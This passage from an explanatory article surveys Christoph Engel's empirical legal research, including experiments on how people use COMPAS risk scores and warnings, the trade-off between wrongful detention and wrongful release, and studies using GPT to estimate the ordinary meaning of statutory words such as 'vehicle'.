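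Nagin concedes that few of these thieves are likely to have had a serious criminal history. He and his colleagues have therefore begun a study in which inmates of an American jail play the thief. This is a good answer to the objection about participants, but not to the one about stakes. The inmates can still lose only a few pounds, because no experimenter may put their freedom at risk. Evidence on how people act when their freedom is at stake has to come from field research such as the Cologne study.

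In *Law and Behavioral Sciences*, Mascini (2016) rejects attempts to explain law and human behavior with a few principles that supposedly apply everywhere. He criticizes a school of sociology and the rational actor of law and economics, though he sees behavioral economics as an opportunity for that field. His criticism therefore applies more to the theories Engel tests than to the results, most of which show people departing from those theories.

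### Can facts about behavior settle what the law should be?

The other objection is that a court has to decide what ought to happen, which no experiment can determine. Engel agrees with much of this. In his 2007 essay, *The Difficult Reception of Rigorous Descriptive Social Science in the Law*, he lists obstacles that critics of empirical work could also cite. Social scientists build value judgments into their models, often without saying so. They want to explain or predict, whereas judges have to decide and are used to considering a case as a whole. The legal system also has reason to guard its autonomy.

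Engel replies that the difficulty depends on what a legal scholar is trying to do. Someone who observes the law from outside can follow the methods of social science. Someone who advises on new legislation can follow them for the core of the problem, but should relax them elsewhere to avoid missing other aspects of it. The hardest case is legal doctrine, where Engel began. He wants academics who know the social science to use its findings to suggest a better reading of a statute or precedent. The findings then become one reason among others for that reading, and the judge remains free to reject it.

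Engel (2017), in *Empirical Methods for the Law*, argues that the standards of social science don't always suit a legal question. A researcher who lacks good evidence can leave a question open, but a legal decision-maker often can't, and has to weigh the risk of a false positive against that of a false negative. In the Cologne case, a false positive would mean paying for support that doesn't work, and a false negative would mean abandoning support that keeps young people from reoffending. Scientists usually take great care to avoid false positives, but the published version (Engel 2018) suggests that a lawyer worried about false negatives may have reason to adjust the significance level.

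This is sensible, but it also gives advocates more room to accept the evidence they like. Zeiler warns of "cherry-picking", which she traces partly to the different purposes of economics and legal scholarship. Engel recognizes that interested parties will try to bias the evidence. He relies on the adversarial principle to limit this, since each side wants to expose the weaknesses in the other's studies. That works best when both sides can afford experts. A tenant or a young offender usually can't, and the judge may then have to assess the statistics alone.

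## How did his work lead to algorithms and language models?

Most of Engel's early experiments concerned people who have to obey the law, but from about 2012 he also studied people who apply it. The working papers listed in EconPapers' *Details about Christoph Engel* include experiments on bias that comes from a person's role in court, experiments on whether holding judicial office motivates people, and a 2020 study of how judges react when their caseload falls. In *Judicial Decision-Making*, Engel (2022) surveyed the experimental evidence, starting from the observation that judges are human and may therefore be subject to the same psychological effects as everyone else.

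By then many American judges were also getting advice from a computer. If judges are as fallible as other people, the advice might help them, depending on how they use it and what is built into it.

### What COMPAS tells a judge

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial program that estimates the risk that a defendant will offend again. Judges in New York, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin, California, Florida and other states receive its predictions, according to *Code is law* (Engel, Linhardt and Schubert, 2024). The program ranks each defendant against a comparison group, such as people on probation, on a scale from 1 to 10. It labels scores up to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The company behind it says judges must decide for themselves how much risk is too much, and doesn't disclose how it calculates the score.

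Outsiders can check the predictions because ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, used freedom of information laws to obtain the scores of several thousand defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found out who had committed a new crime within two years. COMPAS was right about two-thirds of the time. Most of the debate that followed was about whether the program discriminates against black defendants. Engel and his co-authors used the same data to study how such advice affects the person who receives it, and later which mistakes a judge will make by relying on the score.

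### Do people follow the machine, and do warnings help?

Engel's work on algorithms began with *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (2019), an experiment with the computer scientists Nina Grgić-Hlača and Krishna Gummadi. They ran a vignette study because courts that use COMPAS differ from courts that don't in too many other ways for a direct comparison. Laypeople recruited online read fifty real cases from Broward County, each giving the defendant's sex, age, charge and criminal record. They predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years, then saw a computer's prediction and could change their answer.

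The three researchers trained their own program because nobody outside the company knows exactly what a COMPAS score measures. Their program was about as accurate as COMPAS, and they told participants that it was right for 68 percent of defendants. Its advice had only a small effect, mostly making participants more likely to predict that a defendant would not reoffend. The program also made more mistakes in that direction. Of the fifty defendants, 24 had reoffended. The program missed nine of them and wrongly predicted that three others would reoffend.

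In a second study, participants learned after each case what the defendant had done, but this didn't make them more likely to take the advice. In a third, paying them for correct predictions made no difference either. Participants took the advice more often only when the researchers paid them to follow it. If judges behave similarly, a county that buys such a program gets little for its money. But the participants had far less at stake than a judge does.

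The Wisconsin Supreme Court had the opposite worry, that judges would trust the score too much. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), it allowed judges to consider COMPAS at sentencing only if they received written warnings, for example that the company keeps its method secret. Such warnings are a typical legal remedy, since they cost almost nothing and rely on readers to act on them.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested that assumption on 878 Americans with jury experience, again using fifty past cases with known outcomes. According to the summary in Max Planck Law's *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, the warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of how likely a new crime was, but not whether they granted bail. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. The results were essentially the same when the warnings were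 written in plain language and added that the predictions were not very accurate.

One possible explanation is that a warning changes someone's estimate of the risk slightly, but not enough to change whether they would refuse bail. The experiment tested laypeople on bail, whereas the Wisconsin court was concerned with judges at sentencing, so it doesn't prove that the warnings are useless there. More recently, Vicente and Matute (2026) report in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* that such a warning reduces the bias people acquire from an AI system.

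### Who chooses between jailing too many and too few?

A judge who uses predictions to decide whom to detain will sometimes jail a person who would have done no harm and sometimes release one who commits another crime. With the same data and a reasonably good prediction method, reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other. In *Code is law*, whose title comes from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, Engel and his co-authors ask who decides how to balance the two kinds of mistake.

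They took 1,440 defendants from the ProPublica data and worked out what would have happened if a judge had jailed everyone at or above a given score. At a threshold of 4, the judge would have wrongly jailed 577 people (40.1 percent of all defendants) and wrongly released 73 (5.1 percent). At 7, the two errors would have been nearly equal, with 239 people wrongly jailed and 275 wrongly released. The total number of mistakes is lowest at 9, so a judge with any lower threshold jails more harmless people than accuracy alone would justify.

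This happens because most arrested people have a fairly low risk of reoffending, so each time a judge lowers the threshold, the additional detainees are mostly people who would not have reoffended. Engel and colleagues show with simulations that the imbalance would be much smaller if risk were spread evenly among those arrested. A judge who sees only a score and a label cannot know this.

It is debatable whether this is a bias in COMPAS, as Engel and colleagues claim, or just a result of where the judge draws the line. COMPAS labels a score of 4 as low risk, so the most striking figures describe a judge who is stricter than the labels suggest. Engel and colleagues concede that a stricter threshold always means more needless detention, but their better argument is that nobody tells the judge how much more.

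They also trained a neural network to correct the predictions so as to minimize the total number of mistakes at any threshold. On average, the corrected version released 761 of the 926 people who had not reoffended, but it jailed only 201 of the 514 who had. They don't recommend this version over the original. They accept that a legislature may decide that protecting victims justifies a good deal of needless detention, but they object to a private company making that decision inside its software, where voters can't see it. Engel had argued earlier that lawyers must weigh false positives against false negatives, and here he adds that someone with democratic authority should do the weighing.

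### Language models as experimental subjects

Engel's first papers on large language models date from 2023. One, in German, describes questioning GPT about "good faith", a very broad standard in German contract law. That year he, Großmann and Ockenfels also published a toolkit for experiments in which language models interact with one another or with people. Such models appeal to experimenters because they can answer the same question thousands of times for little money, and the researcher can change one sentence and start again.

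Engel's later projects include "Human Realignment" (2025), which examines language models as decision aids for lawyers facing moral dilemmas. He also helped develop Lawma, a small open model trained to classify court opinions, which outperformed GPT-4 at that task. He worked with others on LEXam, which measures how well models answer questions from 340 law exams.

In *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms* (2024), Engel and Richard McAdams, a law professor in Chicago, tested whether GPT could reproduce Americans' answers to a survey about what counts as a vehicle. In American courts, textualist judges give priority to what the words of a statute mean to ordinary people, and most other judges give this some weight. The standard example comes from the philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who asked in 1958 whether a rule against vehicles in the park covers bicycles or roller skates. The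 survey, published by the legal scholar Kevin Tobia in 2020, asked about 25 objects. About 97 percent of respondents said that a truck is a vehicle, 67 percent said so of a bicycle and 5 percent of crutches.

They chose GPT-3.5 Turbo although GPT-4 was already available and more accurate. They feared that the better model would mostly return its single best answer, whereas a judge needs to know whether a reading wins by 99 to 1 or by 51 to 49. For each object they asked the same question 100 times, at a setting that lets the answers vary in line with the probabilities the model assigns to them. They tried four ways of asking:

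| Prompt | GPT's answers | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a vehicle, yes or no? | All 100 answers agreed for 14 of the 25 objects | .0054 |
| Define "vehicle", then classify the object | Even more extreme | .0018 |
| What percentage of survey participants said yes? | Averages close to 50 for almost every object | .0019 |
| How many said yes, from "(almost) none" to "(almost) all"? | Much closer to the survey | .2798 |

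A low p-value means a gap this large would be unlikely if GPT's answers and the survey followed the same distribution. The first three prompts therefore failed, including the second, which used a technique that often improves a model's answers. The fourth prompt passed, though Engel and McAdams point out that failing to find a difference doesn't prove the two distributions match.

That caution is justified because the test compares the overall spread of 25 percentages without checking whether the same objects received them. A model could pass even if it swapped the percentages for trucks and crutches. With the successful prompt, GPT put the drone at about 76 percent, compared with 19 percent in the survey. The benchmark may also be weaker than it looks. Engel and McAdams describe it as the answers of 2,835 people, but all its percentages are multiples of 1/73, so probably only 73 of them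 judged this list.

They then used the fourth prompt to add context. When they mentioned that the word appears in a rule for a park, the drone's figure fell to about 55 percent. When they asked about meaning in the 1950s, it fell to 41 or 22 percent, depending on whether the prompt started from clear examples or from a definition. They consider this useful because it shows the parties what they really disagree about, in this case mainly whether the court should look to current or historical meaning.

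GPT was also more likely to call something a vehicle when the rule was part of criminal law. A bicycle scored 82 percent under a rule that increases the punishment for violent crimes committed with a vehicle. American courts, by contrast, are supposed to read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favor. Engel and McAdams object to the result and suspect that it reflects American attitudes to punishment in the training data. The problem resembles the one in *Code is law*, because a judge who relied on the model could adopt a harsher policy without noticing.

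They address the comparison with COMPAS. GPT is also proprietary, but they argue that the public doesn't know how editors write dictionary definitions either. They add that anyone can question GPT in ordinary language, whereas COMPAS is a tool for officials. They advise lawyers to use only prompts that someone has tested against human answers, repeat each prompt many times, and combine the results with other evidence.

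### A legal commentary without a legal scholar

In many countries, law professors write commentaries that summarize the case law and doctrine on a statute or treaty for practitioners. Johannes Kruse and Engel asked whether language models could write an entire commentary. They chose the guarantee of freedom of assembly in the European Convention on Human Rights, the treaty that Engel had examined as a doctrinal scholar in his 1993 book on private broadcasters.

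In a study described in the abstract of a talk at the University of Hong Kong Faculty of Law (2025), Kruse and Engel had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2 Instruct each write a full commentary. They compared the results with the European Court of Human Rights' own guide, which they regard as the best commentary by human authors. They used standard measures for comparing texts and had a language model grade the commentaries, so they didn't need to pay lawyers to read them. By these measures, all three models' commentaries were on par with the court's guide.

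How much this means depends on the grader. A language model may reward a clear and complete text and overlook a misread judgment, which is the mistake a practitioner would mind most. The court's guide is also a rather convenient benchmark because it reports the court's own rulings. Someone writing a German commentary is also expected to criticize rulings and propose answers to questions that no court has decided. The study gives good reason to think that models can take over the summarizing, but it offers less evidence about the arguing, which German legal scholars tend to value more.

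### "The Law – An Impossible Discipline"

In his lifetime award lecture in September 2024, Engel tried to explain why language models matter for the study of judges. The keywords of the published version, Engel (2024), in *The Law*, include the theory of judicial decision-making, the adversarial system and large language models. He gave a talk with almost the same title in Berlin in January 2026, and the abstract in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The Law* (2026) sets out the argument.

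Engel starts by asking how judges can decide case after case without disastrous results when they know that they only partly understand the conflict and that the parties will do what they can to mislead them. Psychologists can explain how people make decisions with poor information, but he doubts that these explanations fit real courts, where institutions heavily constrain what a judge can do.

Judges work under all these constraints at once. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether having to give written reasons makes judges decide more carefully. The same judges also hear both sides, follow precedent and face appeals, and the researcher can't compare them with an otherwise identical court where judges don't have to give reasons. Engel concludes that it is almost impossible to isolate the effect of any one of these constraints.

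A researcher can give a language model the same case a hundred times with an instruction to write reasons and a hundred times without it. The comparison directly shows only what happens when a court delegates decisions to an algorithm, which Engel considers worth studying in its own right. He then draws cautious conclusions about human judges by analogy.

"Almost impossible" is probably too strong. In *Lucky You*, Engel himself had estimated the effect of one such feature, how long judges have served together. American researchers have gone further by running an experiment on a working judge, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). They varied whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for people awaiting trial. In the preliminary data, the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions, much as advice had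 little effect on the laypeople in Engel's 2019 experiment. A follow-up analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found that when the judge and the system disagreed, the system's recommendation tended to be harsher.

A court may agree to withhold a risk score in some cases, but it can hardly withhold the right to appeal or to be heard, so Engel has a point about the central features of a trial. The weak part of his proposal is the analogy between models and judges. A model told to give reasons may write better decisions because of how it generates text, while a judge may do so for fear of looking foolish on appeal.

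### Do the models reflect how people use words?

Critics of using language models in court have mostly objected to treating their output as evidence of what words mean. In a 2024 insurance case, the federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom consulted language models about the word "landscaping" and recommended them to other judges. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by American law professors, traces part of Newsom's argument for using them to Engel and McAdams. The post objects that the "probability" in their article is only the probability that GPT will say yes, which may have little to do with how people use the word.

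Engel and McAdams call the figure a proxy for the public's understanding and justify it by the comparison with Tobia's survey. They argue that people can see that a chess program wins without understanding how it works. This is a fair answer for "vehicle", but most disputed words have no survey. If there were one, a judge could simply use it, and without one the judge has to trust that a prompt that worked for vehicles will also work for landscaping. Engel and McAdams call their method "good enough" for now and ask for more testing.

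The other common complaint is that the answers are unstable. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) raises it against Newsom's opinions and a similar proposal for contracts. The table above somewhat supports this complaint, since three of four sensible prompts gave misleading results. A lawyer who is free to choose the prompt can probably find one that favors the client.

These results come from a model that is now several generations old. Kruse later used GPT-4o to simulate Tobia's 2,835 participants one by one, giving each a realistic demographic profile. The answers were much closer to the survey than those Engel and McAdams got, with a p-value of .915 on the same test. This eases their fear that a more capable model would hide the variety of human opinion, at least if the researcher asks it to play many different people. Kruse also proposes an "Ordinary Meaning Bot" with a prompt that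 users can't change, to guard against prompt-shopping.

But the survey had been public for years, so the model may have learned the results during training. Kruse discusses this possibility. A more convincing test would use words whose survey data are still unpublished.

### His views since retirement

Engel has become more ambitious about language models since he left the institute. In an October 2025 lecture at the University of Hong Kong Faculty of Law, he discussed five uses: treating legal texts as data, predicting behavior that matters to the law, interpreting legal terms, doing legal research, and handling cases. The first is already routine in empirical work, while the last would replace part of what judges do. He expects the technology to change legal research "quite profoundly", but deliberately left normative concerns and legal obstacles out of the lecture.

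Engel knows that those obstacles are considerable. The 2019 article on bail said that handing the decision entirely to a machine would be illegal, and that the German constitution guarantees a hearing before a competent judge. *Code is law* described the judge's personal responsibility for the outcome as the most important safeguard against mistakes. In the abstract for his Berlin talk, Engel calls the delegation of judging to algorithms "no longer futuristic" and presents it as something to investigate, without saying whether courts should do it.
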